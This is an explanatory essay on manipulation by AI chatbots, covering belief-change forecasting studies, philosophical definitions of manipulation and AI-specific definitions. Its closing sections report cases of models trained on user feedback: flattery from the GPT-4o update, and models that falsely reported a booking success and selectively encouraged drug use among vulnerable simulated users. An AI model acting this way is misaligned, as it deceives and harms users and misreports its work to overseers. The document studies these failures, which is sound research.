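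Some of the gap may come from unreliable labels, which weaken any correlation. Two annotators who labelled the tactics in 98 turns of conversation chose the same label only 55% of the time. The comparison also ignored the direction of belief change, so a saver put off by a pushy reply counted the same as one persuaded by it. The type of chatbot the researchers assigned to people did help predict direction, as those who talked to a chatbot with a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief as people in the comparison conditions.

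The detectors can still be useful for their own purpose, because they can correctly find guilt-tripping in a transcript even if the guilt-tripping failed.

### Asking a language model to forecast the change

Shen and colleagues also tried a more direct method. They gave four language models the statement, the participant's first rating and the full conversation, and asked each model to predict the second rating. The table compares the predicted changes with the actual ones.

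| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average miss, in points | Average error, with its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

These correlations are far higher than the detectors' and well beyond chance, but the models' average errors are less impressive. Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for everybody would have given an average error of 15.7 points. GPT-4o beat that by little more than a point, and Gemini and Llama did slightly worse. A model can rank the changes roughly correctly and still get their sizes wrong, particularly when many people's ratings hardly change. None of the four models is current by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

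On average, GPT-4o predicted people's second ratings slightly too low, Gemini and Llama predicted them too high, and DeepSeek showed no clear bias in either direction. Shen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o treats people's beliefs as more stable than they are. The average signed error is not enough to establish this, because predicting too large a fall lowers it just as much as predicting too small a rise.

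The task was also easier than predicting what an utterance will do to a belief. The models read the whole conversation, including the participant's replies, and a reply such as "that makes sense, I'll look into it" suggests that the belief changed. They also saw the first rating, which helps because someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to rise. The correlations do not show how much the chatbot's own words contributed to the predictions.

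GPT-4o did best, with a correlation of 0.54, on conversations with a personalised chatbot that had a harmful incentive. All four models did worst when the chatbot was personalised and prosocial, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues think an overt strategy may make its effect easier to predict. That is plausible, but each version of the chatbot had only about 170 participants, and three of the four models made errors that did not differ reliably in size between versions.

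### What a correlation of 0.4 is good for

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. For a correlation of 0.4, that share is 0.16, or 16%. The forecast does not account for the other 84% of the variation in how people's beliefs changed.

That can still be useful for comparing groups. If predicted and actual changes both followed a bell curve, and actual changes had a standard deviation of 22 points, as they did here, the average change in the fifth of conversations with the highest predictions would be about 25 points higher than in the fifth with the lowest. Belief changes in PUPPET cluster around zero, so the true figure would differ somewhat. A company with time to read only a few hundred transcripts could rank them by predicted change to decide which to read first.

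Averages are easier to forecast than individuals because random errors tend to cancel out. If a forecast typically misses each person by 20 points, the average over 400 people should be off by only about 1 point (20 divided by the square root of 400). Bias does not cancel out, so adding another thousand similar people would not correct Llama's average, which was 2.8 points too high across more than a thousand people.

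A correlation of 0.4 does little to help predict how much one person's belief will change. Guessing the average change for everyone, without using the conversations, would give a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. The best straight-line forecast with a correlation of 0.4 would reduce that to about 20 points (22 × √0.84). The four models' typical errors, calculated in the same way, ranged from 20 to 22 points. If a model predicts that a saver who starts at 40 will finish at 50, a typical error could mean that she finishes as low as 30, less favorable to the fund than when she started, or as high as 70.

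Predicting which of two people will show the higher change is only a little easier. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the person with the higher forecast would do so about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A regulator could not use such a forecast to decide whether a chatbot had changed the hurried saver's mind.

### Replacing the hearer with a model

Testing chatbots on people is slow, and exposing people to manipulation raises ethical problems. Some researchers therefore use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the person talking to the chatbot. AI-LieDar has 2,160 simulated episodes, and PersuSafety tests unethical persuasion in simulated dialogues. Shen and colleagues list both among the benchmarks that nobody has checked against changes in real people's beliefs.

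Part of PUPPET comes close to testing simulated users. In a second round of forecasts, the researchers gave the models a detailed profile of each participant, including age, work, income, personality, moral values and trust in AI. A good simulation would need to predict a person's reactions from such a profile. Only DeepSeek's correlation improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424. GPT-4o's fell from 0.460 to 0.453, Llama's fell from 0.436 to 0.430, and Gemini's barely changed.

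These results do not refute Field and Ramsay's expectation that a hearer's existing views matter a great deal. The profiles described people in general terms and may have left out relevant details, such as whether a particular saver trusted this chatbot about this fund. The participants' own messages may also have revealed much of what the profiles would have added.

A simulated user has no such messages to draw on and has to invent both the replies and the final rating. Its predictions for individuals are therefore unlikely to be better than those of a similar model that has read the real conversation. It might still estimate an average well enough to show which of two chatbots is more persuasive, but only a comparison with real people can establish whether it does. The result could also depend on which model plays the user. If simulated savers inherit the biases in the table, the same chatbot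 would appear more persuasive when Llama plays the savers than when GPT-4o does.

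## What separates manipulation from other influence?

Iago can manipulate Othello with a question about a handkerchief, but an honest friend could ask the same question without manipulating him. Philosophers have been trying to define the difference since the 1970s. Joel Rudinow, who published one of the first papers on the subject in 1978, remarked that everyone he talked to knew at once what he meant by manipulation and had examples ready. Shlomo Cohen, who quotes him, reviews the definitions proposed since then and suspects that none fits all the examples.

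Most of these definitions start from the idea that manipulation is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. That leaves flattery, nagging, guilt trips, scare stories and misleading statistics, along with a good deal that seems innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three rough groups, according to whether they describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. (Its author, Robert Noggle, has defended two of the definitions it discusses.)

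### Three versions of one sentence

The chatbot in the savings example told its users, "People in your position who waited have regretted it." Suppose the company running the chatbot chose this sentence, so that there are aims to assess. Whether a system can manipulate people when nobody intends it to is a separate dispute. The company might have chosen the sentence in any of three situations.

1. The sentence is true and relevant. A survey found that most savers of the user's age and income who left their money where it was came to regret it, mainly because prices rose faster than their savings. The company uses the sentence because it bears on the user's choice.
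2. The sentence is true, but the company chose it to frighten people. Some savers who waited regretted it, and about as many who moved their money regretted that. The company knows both facts and mentions only the first, because fear of regret makes people invest the same evening.
3. The company invented the claim. Nobody has ever asked savers what they regret.

### Going around reason or interfering with it

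Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the encyclopedia). Lawrence Stern described manipulation as subverting or bypassing a person's rational or moral capacities. Cohen thinks this "bypass or subvert" account is now the most popular.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason best fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message flashes past too quickly to notice and makes the viewer want a Coke without having thought about it. Although such advertising probably doesn't work that way, almost everyone would call it manipulation if it did. But if manipulation has to bypass reason this completely, guilt trips and flattery don't count, and neither does almost anything a chatbot could write, since the user reads the words and thinks about them.

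Defining manipulation as any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons is too broad. Cohen's examples are smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Both are attempts to influence someone without offering a reason, and most people would call them good manners. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets are a harder case. They may give smokers no new information, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) includes them among eight cases for readers to judge, along with a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees.

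Defenders of the definition can reply that some emotions are part of good reasoning. Fear of lung cancer fits the facts about smoking, so a picture that causes this fear helps the smoker to think. This seems right, but as the encyclopedia points out, we would then need a way to tell manipulative emotional appeals from fair ones, which is roughly what the definition was meant to provide.

Some recent accounts drop the idea of bypassing. On Massimo Renzo's view, a manipulator uses the target's reasoning by interfering with her efforts to respond to the reasons she has. The second version of the savings sentence fits this view well. The hurried user reasons that if waiting leads to regret, he had better not wait, and the company is counting on him to reason this way. Accounts like Renzo's still have to specify which reasons matter, since a person may have reason to do different things depending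 on whether we consider morality, self-interest or her own view of her situation.

The invented claim is awkward for these accounts because a user who believes it can reason faultlessly from a bad premise. Raz's wording concerns how a person reaches decisions, so it may not cover this case. Renzo's probably does, since the user ends up acting on a reason that doesn't exist.

### Tricking someone into a mistake

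In 1996 Noggle defined manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that govern them. A belief violates its norm if it is false, attention if it settles on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this trickery account the most influential, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's work the most significant effort to clarify the concept.

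Iago is the example that best supports the account. He gives Othello a false belief, an unfounded suspicion and a rage that the facts don't justify, and the definition covers all three. It also explains what is wrong with the second version of the savings sentence. The user believes nothing false about the savers who waited, but the company wants him to fear waiting more than the evidence warrants, and to think about one group's regrets and forget the other's.

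The company might object that selecting facts can't be a fault, because every answer has to leave something out. The encyclopedia answers a similar defence with the example of a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. One passenger deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, to make him late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what he did.

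Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whether a mistake is judged by the influencer's own view or by the facts. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills require only that the influencer regard the belief, emotion or reason as faulty. Jason Hanna requires it to be faulty in fact. Suppose the employee who wrote the savings sentence sincerely but wrongly thinks that anyone who waits should be terrified. He manipulates nobody by the first standard, but he may by the second. To apply the first standard, an investigator would need to find out what the employee believed; to apply the second, she would need the figures on savers.

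Anne Barnhill's definition adds a condition about the target's interests. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that she "falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion" in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, not in her self-interest. (These ideals are standards for good beliefs and fitting emotions, not the person's ambitions.) The added condition excludes some harmless tricks. For example, a host who overpraises a shy guest's joke to draw him into the conversation gives him a slightly false belief, but the praise probably benefits him.

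The condition seems to wrongly exclude manipulation that benefits the person manipulated. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. If a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, he serves her interests, though it would have been better to use another method. Barnhill could reply that the condition only requires the mistake to be "typically" harmful. If the friend inflated the woman's fears, he led her into a kind of mistake that usually harms people, even though it helped this time. By the same reasoning, the frightening savings sentence could count as manipulation even if the fund doubled in value. But this reply depends on how broadly we describe the mistake, because exaggerated fear may be bad for people in general even if exaggerated fear of a violent partner is not.

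A bigger difficulty for trickery accounts is that some manipulators don't trick anyone. Another of Sunstein's cases is a father who wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He tells the child that he spent years raising them, that it wasn't always fun and that he may not live much longer. All of this could be true, and the child may fully understand what the father is doing.

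### Pressure without force

The father's appeal works by pressure. In their 1986 work on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a range of cases between convincing a patient to take a drug and forcing him to. In their example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient isn't persuaded that the drug is his best option, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Nobody has deceived him, but it still seems natural to say that the doctor manipulated him.

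Pressure fails as a complete definition of manipulation because some manipulators put no pressure on anyone, such as those who only misdirect people's attention. But according to the encyclopedia, most supporters of the pressure account claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure.

An invented statistic doesn't pressure anyone just by being false. The frightening version of the savings sentence might, depending on what counts as pressure. If pressure means making things worse for people who refuse, as the doctor does by being upset, then the company applies none, because it won't do anything to savers who wait. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver describe pressure more loosely, as something a manipulator brings to bear on the "manipulable features" of a person's motivation. Fear of regret could well be one of these.

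One way to cover both kinds of case is to join the two accounts with an "or". In 1978 Rudinow defined manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This fits more examples than either half alone, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work through mistakes. A tricked person adopts a faulty belief or emotion, while a person who gives in to pressure acts against her own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may think all along that he shouldn't. But he may also sensibly decide that a month of peace is worth the price of a phone, in which case the same nagging has worked without any mistake on his part.

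### Influence the hearer does not notice

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Framing effects fit this account well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A patient can understand everything the surgeon says without noticing that the choice between two equivalent figures has affected his decision.

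Nagging is again the obvious counterexample, because it would be hard to overlook. Some philosophers respond that manipulators hide the intention behind the influence. Radim Belohrad writes that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. That is true of Iago, but the teenager intends to get a phone, and the parent knows it. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the methods obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. According to the encyclopedia, even this may be too strict, since nagging and peer pressure don't seem to depend on anyone being able to deny what they want.

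A defender could also deny that these cases are manipulation and call nagging a form of pressure instead. That would depart from ordinary usage, but it would leave a fairly clear concept that fits many of the worries about chatbots with hidden instructions.

On this account, the savings sentence can be manipulative for one reader but not for another. In the second version, the hurried user doesn't realise why the company chose the sentence and can't easily find out, so its influence is hidden from him. The wary user suspects a sales pitch. If she has guessed roughly how the sentence is meant to influence her, its influence isn't hidden, and the company hasn't manipulated her.

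If hidden intentions are enough, even the true and relevant version could be manipulative. Suppose the company sincerely thinks the survey matters to the user, but also earns a commission, which it hides by pretending to be disinterested. Belohrad's wording seems to count this as manipulation. That may be right about the company's conduct, but it is an odd description of the user's decision if he studied a sound survey and based his decision on it.

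### Influence that ignores reasons

Michael Klenk (2022) compares manipulation to negligence. On his account, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons for those people to do, think or feel what the manipulators want. They don't have to plan a deception or apply pressure. A company would be a clear case if it tried out fifty sentences and kept the one that sold best, without checking whether it told customers anything useful.

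On Klenk's account, the frightening and invented versions of the savings sentence are both manipulative, and the true and relevant version counts as non-manipulative only because of how the company chose it. If the company had chosen that same sentence because of its sales figures and learned about the survey afterwards, the choice would count as manipulative, even though the user would have received the same sound reason to invest. Cohen's job applicant may also be a problem for the account. He wears a suit because people in suits get hired, and he may never ask himself whether the suit gives the employer a reason to hire him.

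A defender could say that a suit shows the applicant takes the interview seriously. But on this account, whether he is being manipulative depends on whether he cared about revealing reasons, not on what the suit happens to reveal. It might be better to accept that he is being slightly manipulative and deny that there is much wrong with it.

Klenk's account does better than Marcia Baron's broader one, which also looks at the influencer's frame of mind. Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, how much and for what ends a person tries to influence others. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop. He is trying too hard to influence the other person, but he doesn't seem to be manipulating her. Klenk can explain why, because good arguments reveal reasons, and on his account offering them for that purpose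 isn't manipulation.

### Does manipulation need a definition?

Cohen's own theory, as the encyclopedia summarises it, gives up the search for conditions that every case must meet. He thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make that comparison more apt:

- the influencer means to work on the person in this way;
- the influence gets into the target's head;
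- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities;
- it is not transparent;
- it has effects the target doesn't want;
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation.

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and many of them vary in degree, so no sharp boundary separates clear manipulation from innocent influence. Dressing up for a job interview is far from the clear cases, because employers expect it and the suit exploits no great vulnerability. The second version of the savings sentence comes much closer, because it plays on a fear, conceals half the relevant facts and may leave the user with an investment he didn't want.

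Cohen (2025) also denies that manipulation is inherently bad and calls it a "lubricant" of social frictions. On this view, a host who flatters a shy guest would be manipulating the guest without doing anything wrong. Sunstein agrees that a manipulative act can be good, and therefore prefers to define manipulation before judging it.

Cohen's theory makes the disagreements easier to understand, but it would be hard to use for counting cases of manipulation, because two people could agree on every fact about a conversation and still give different weights to concealment and vulnerability. After publishing her definition, Barnhill suggested a more practical approach for applied ethics, which is to identify the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. For the savings sentence, this would mean asking whether a company may tell customers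 about one group's regrets and leave out the other's. People could answer that without agreeing on what manipulation is.

### Verdicts on the savings sentence

The table shows what each account implies about the three versions, assuming that the company has no hidden motive in the first.

| Account | True and relevant | True, but chosen to frighten | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason completely | No | No, because the user thinks about it | No, for the same reason |
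| Subverting reason (Raz, Renzo) | No | Yes | Probably yes for Renzo, doubtful for Raz |
| Trickery (Noggle in 1996) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | Only if playing on fear counts as pressure | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Yes, for a user who can't easily see how it works | Yes, for a user who believes it |
| Disregard for reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes |
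| Faulty attitudes against the target's interests (Barnhill) | No | Yes, for a user who becomes too frightened | Yes, for a user who believes it |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | Few features | Many features | Several features |

These answers come from applying short definitions to an invented case, and the philosophers might want to add details. Still, under most of the accounts, a true sentence can be manipulative, so checking a chatbot's claims for accuracy would miss some of what these philosophers mean by manipulation.

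The invented claim gets a more mixed response than the frightening truth, even though many people would think it worse. One reason is that we already call it a lie, and if the user believes it, the company has deceived him. Philosophers disagree about how deception relates to manipulation. Robert Goodin held in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive, while trickery accounts like Noggle's treat deception as one kind of manipulation among several. Cohen argued in 2018 that a manipulator can intentionally cause a false belief without deceiving anyone. *Deceiving versus manipulating* disputes parts of his argument but holds that such cases are even more common than he suggested.

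### Can an attempt at manipulation fail?

The verb "manipulate" usually implies that the influence succeeded, as "convince" does, while the adjective "manipulative" can describe an attempt that fails. "She manipulated him into buying the fund, but he didn't buy it" contradicts itself, just as "She convinced him, but he didn't believe her" does. But "Her advice was manipulative, but he ignored it" makes sense.

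Noggle's definitions illustrate the difference between attempting to manipulate someone and succeeding. In 1996, he defined "manipulative action" as an attempt. In 2021, he wrote that a manipulated person "is gotten to do something" despite having had no initial inclination to do it, which requires the attempt to work. The two definitions are compatible if the first is about being manipulative and the second is about manipulating someone. Rudinow avoided the ambiguity by defining attempting to manipulate.

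Other accounts lean one way or the other:

- **Bypassing or subverting reason.** Raz's manipulation "perverts" how a person decides, so it has to have an effect. One definition of this type that Cohen quotes requires "intentionally and successfully influencing someone".
- **Pressure.** Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient gives in, but Kligman and Culver describe when an attempt becomes manipulative, and the doctor's pressure would have been the same if the patient had refused.
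- **Hidden influence.** Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as influencing people, so a message that changes nothing doesn't qualify.
- **Disregard for reasons.** Klenk also writes of influencing someone, but the disregard he objects to is there before anyone reads the message.
- **Faulty attitudes against the target's interests.** Barnhill's target actually has to fall short of an ideal.

An attempt that has no effect on the hearer's thinking can still be manipulation if the fault lies in the influencer's aims or carelessness, but not if the fault lies in what happens to the hearer's thinking.

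The savers in the first section show that success can also be complicated. Suppose they all received the second version, which the company chose in order to frighten people. The hurried user became afraid and invested, so the company manipulated him. The wary user turned away from the fund and left her money where it was, and it would be strange to say that the company had manipulated her into doing so.

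The careful user received a manipulative message and her rating rose, as the company wanted, but it rose because of figures she had looked up. If she understood those figures properly and wasn't unduly frightened, the company didn't manipulate her. Someone who knew only that the message was manipulative and that her rating rose would wrongly conclude that the company had manipulated her.

A test therefore needs different evidence for different claims. To show that a reply was manipulative, a researcher needs evidence about the reply and how it was chosen, such as whether it was true, what it left out and what it was for. On accounts where an attempt can be manipulative even if it fails, she doesn't need a user. To show that the chatbot manipulated someone, she also needs evidence that the fault in the influence made the person's belief or choice different from what it would otherwise have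 been.

A model's propensity to use manipulative tactics is relevant to the first claim, and its efficacy in changing beliefs or behaviour is part of the evidence for the second. High scores on both don't show that the tactics caused the change, because a model could use many scare tactics but persuade people mainly with the figures it cites. Any test of whether people were manipulated needs to address this causal link, though designing a test that can detect it is a further problem.

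### How members of the public sort the techniques

Philosophers usually test a definition of manipulation against their own sense of what counts. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) instead asked 164 participants in the United Kingdom to rate 40 techniques taken from earlier research. The list originally had 42, but they dropped two that confused people in a pilot study. Participants imagined a conversation in which someone wanted them to hand over money, work for free or do something illegal, then rated each technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated how harmful each technique was, how likely it was to work on them, how much choice it left them and how hidden the speaker's intentions would be.

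At the ends of the scale, presenting logical reasons averaged 1.9 and threats averaged 6.6, much as expected. Eliciting guilt averaged 4.5 and peer pressure 4.9, both on the coercion side of manipulation. The ratings for hidden intentions, however, were contrary to what many definitions would lead us to expect.

| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Hidden intentions (7 = most hidden) |
|---|---|---|
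| Presenting logical reasons | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Using humour | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Eliciting guilt | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Applying peer pressure | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Making threats | 6.6 | 1.7 |

Participants thought that friendliness and humour would hide a speaker's intentions better than guilt or peer pressure. This seems to support the usual objection to the hidden-influence account, since people consider guilt trips close to manipulation but expect to see through them.

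Muir and colleagues also used a statistical procedure to group the ratings by harm, hiddenness and position on the main scale. This produced two groups, which they named persuasion and manipulative-coercion, but no separate group for manipulation. Of the 40 techniques, 18 belonged mainly to the persuasion group and 12 to the other. The remaining 10, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, could have gone in either.

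The public may still see a difference between manipulation and coercion. The scale placed manipulation halfway between persuasion and coercion, so participants could not say that it differs from both in some other respect, as the trickery account implies. The number of groups also depended on which ratings the researchers analyzed. When they included all five, three of five runs produced three groups, although these were poorly separated.

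An average near 4 can also be misleading. Giving compliments averaged 3.6 and making a request averaged 3.5, but the standard deviation was 1.2 for compliments and 2.2 for requests. Ratings of compliments stayed fairly close to the manipulation point, while ratings of requests varied much more. An ordinary request seems unlikely to be manipulative, and its average probably reflects disagreement about whether a request is harmless or leaves the hearer little choice.

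Judgments like these can show how people use the word, and anyone proposing a definition that conflicts badly with common usage needs to explain why. The judgments can also differ between people. Participants who most disliked being influenced rated the techniques as more harmful, more effective and more covert than those who minded least, although one group had only 21 people and the other 16. Wary and trusting users may disagree about whether the same chatbot reply is manipulative.

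The study is weaker evidence about which definition is correct. Participants received dictionary definitions of persuasion, manipulation and coercion, so their answers partly reflect those definitions. They also read a description of the technique, imagined a persuader who wanted something from them, and judged whether they would notice the persuader's intentions. Someone who is sure she would spot a guilt trip may not spot one from a friend, or from a chatbot that seems concerned about her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition depends on what people actually notice, which the study didn't test.

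Most importantly, participants rated techniques without a context, but the philosophical accounts depend on details of the context. "Presenting information or evidence" averaged 2.2, well toward persuasion. All three versions of the savings sentence look like information, including the one the company made up. A study could give people the three versions with their backgrounds and ask which are manipulative. That would show whether people care more about truth, purpose or concealment. It still wouldn't settle the definition, because Sunstein asks whether a definition should follow the majority when people's intuitions diverge, and surveying those intuitions can't resolve that question.

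## Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Most philosophical accounts of manipulation assume that the manipulator wants something. Iago wants Othello to suspect his wife, and the father in California wants a visit. The savings sentence is fairly easy to judge if a company chose it to frighten people. But suppose the company trained its chatbot to earn good ratings from customers, and the chatbot began telling hesitant savers that people who waited had regretted it. No employee wrote the sentence or knew about it.

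The hurried saver is as frightened as he would be if someone had planned to frighten him. But if manipulation requires an intention, it is unclear who manipulated him, or whether anyone did.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, studied manipulation that no designer intends. They found four ideas in earlier definitions (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and asked how researchers could detect each in an AI system.

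A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from the system's decisions to the things they affect and on to the reward. For the savings chatbot, one path might run from the reply to the customer's fear, then to his decision to invest, and then to his rating. Because this path passes through his fear, the system has an incentive to influence that fear. The result depends on how researchers draw the diagram, including whether they treat the customer's fear and his beliefs about the fund as one variable or two. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since training may never produce it. Manipulation is also possible without an incentive, because a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, though this is extremely unlikely.

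Carroll and colleagues use intent to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. On their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status. They also discuss a proposal, based on criminal law, that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is the hard condition to check, because nobody can directly observe what a language model expects to happen. But a definition without intent might count a system as manipulative for trying a manipulative reply once, through random exploration during training.

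Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people about this is unreliable, since they may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues instead suggest measuring how poorly people understand the system. That seems a very rough substitute, because few users could explain how a chatbot works, even an honest one.

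They also think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if he agrees to it and coerced if he doesn't. A teenager's nagging fits neither category, because it is open and unwelcome but hardly coercive.

Researchers can measure harm by comparing how a person fares with how they would have fared without the system's action. Comparing the person with their starting beliefs works poorly, because people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news service keeps them informed. Some researchers try to estimate how the person would have changed on their own. But if the person would have drifted toward more extreme politics, someone has to decide whether that drift is an acceptable standard. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid such judgments, but a program that picks maths exercises to help students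 learn would then count as manipulative.

### A definition that leaves intent out

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already proposed a definition for systems that act only by producing text. On their definition, a system's communication is manipulative if:

1. a human registers something from the system;
2. the human responds in a way that benefits the system; and
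3. the response happens because the communication bypassed the human's rational deliberation, because the human adopted a faulty mental state, or because the human was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not complying.

The hurried saver meets condition 1 by reading the sentence. "Benefits" in condition 2 can mean a higher reward in training, so if people who invest give better ratings, his decision to invest benefits the chatbot. Under this condition, a false statement that frightens a saver but doesn't benefit the system would be a mistake rather than manipulation. Condition 3 joins the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts with an "or", so meeting any one is enough. The saver meets it because his exaggerated fear is a faulty mental state.

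The definition does not require the system to intend anything. Kenton and colleagues take the same approach to deception, partly because ascribing intent to AI systems is difficult. Their definition does require the human to respond, so a manipulative message that the wary saver ignores would not count.

They worry most that the definition is too broad. It could include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, a story that plays on the reader's emotions, or a joke that works by briefly making the listener believe something false. They suggest that some entertainment might not count if the system makes clear that it is entertaining. Otherwise they accept the breadth, because for safety purposes they would rather know about all such behaviour, even when it helps people. That is a good reason to use the definition to flag possible problems, but a company accused of manipulation could fairly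 ask for a narrower one.

The definition may also be too narrow. Training a model only to predict the next word doesn't reward it for how readers respond. If the model copies a guilt trip from the novels and sales emails it learned from, the guilt trip seems to count as an error under condition 2 rather than as manipulation, however well it works. Carroll and colleagues argue, relatedly, that finding a system's incentives requires looking at its whole training setup, including the data.

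### Acting as if it aimed at an effect

A definition can include intent without assuming that the system has a mind. On a functional view, a system acts as if it aims at an effect when it would change its output if that output stopped producing the effect. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a similar test, due to Ward and colleagues, which supposes that the effect is guaranteed. By this test, the chatbot intended to make the saver invest if it would have written something else had he been certain to invest anyway.

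To try the first version on the savings chatbot, suppose it earns a reward whenever a user invests. It can open with the regret sentence or with the fund's past returns and fees. A researcher builds two simulated environments that differ only in how users react, with these made-up results:

| Environment | Users who invest after the regret sentence | Users who invest after the figures |
|---|---|---|
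| The sentence works | 30 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| The sentence has stopped working | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 |

She trains one copy of the chatbot in each environment. If the copy from the upper row uses the regret sentence and the other copy uses the figures, then the choice of sentence depends on its effect on investment. If both copies use the regret sentence, something else must explain it, such as sales emails in the chatbot's training text.

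The test doesn't show that the aim or the method is wrong, since a good teacher also drops an explanation that has stopped working. The researcher could also keep users' reactions the same and change the facts, so that most savers who waited were glad they did. If the chatbot could see those facts and still used the regret sentence, its behaviour would show the indifference that Klenk objects to in the carelessness account.

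The test may also reveal more about the training process than about the finished chatbot. Once training ends, the chatbot may have no way to detect that the sentence no longer works, so it could keep frightening savers for years. Under the functional test, the chatbot would then have no aim at investment, even though it uses the sentence only because doing so once earned rewards.

### Incentives that nobody wanted

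Designers reward a chatbot for something easy to record, such as a thumbs-up. Frightening people may be one way of getting it, even though few designers would reward that deliberately. If frightened savers invest and then feel relieved, they may rate the conversation highly, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like the ones they received.

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The designers did not want this behaviour, since the company's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and it began withdrawing the update three days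 later. It is less clear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and thought the combination had weakened the main reward signal.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, better isolated the effect of user reactions. They trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn the heart emoji that users leave on about 0.1% of its replies. In a live test, the version with the strongest training of this kind received 28% more hearts than a version without it, and its tone became more "bubbly". When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often leave a heart as they say goodbye. The farewell is hardly manipulative, but the model learned from real users' behaviour to use it as a trick for getting reactions. *CharacterFlywheel*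 (2026) reports a similar bias toward flattering endings in another chatbot in public use. That chatbot's developers decided not to train directly on predicted user reactions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking replies.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B, a small model now long out of date, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Simulated users gave poor ratings when told about the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

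In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by background information that made gameable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When the researchers showed the trained model two descriptions of one person that differed only in these character traits, it gave harmful encouragement in one case but not in the other.

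That comparison resembles the test with two environments, because the model's reply changed with the kind of user who would reward it. But it may show only that the model had learned to associate certain descriptions with certain replies. The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, and this reasoning often expressed willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good. Williams and colleagues are rightly cautious about calling this intent, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answer.

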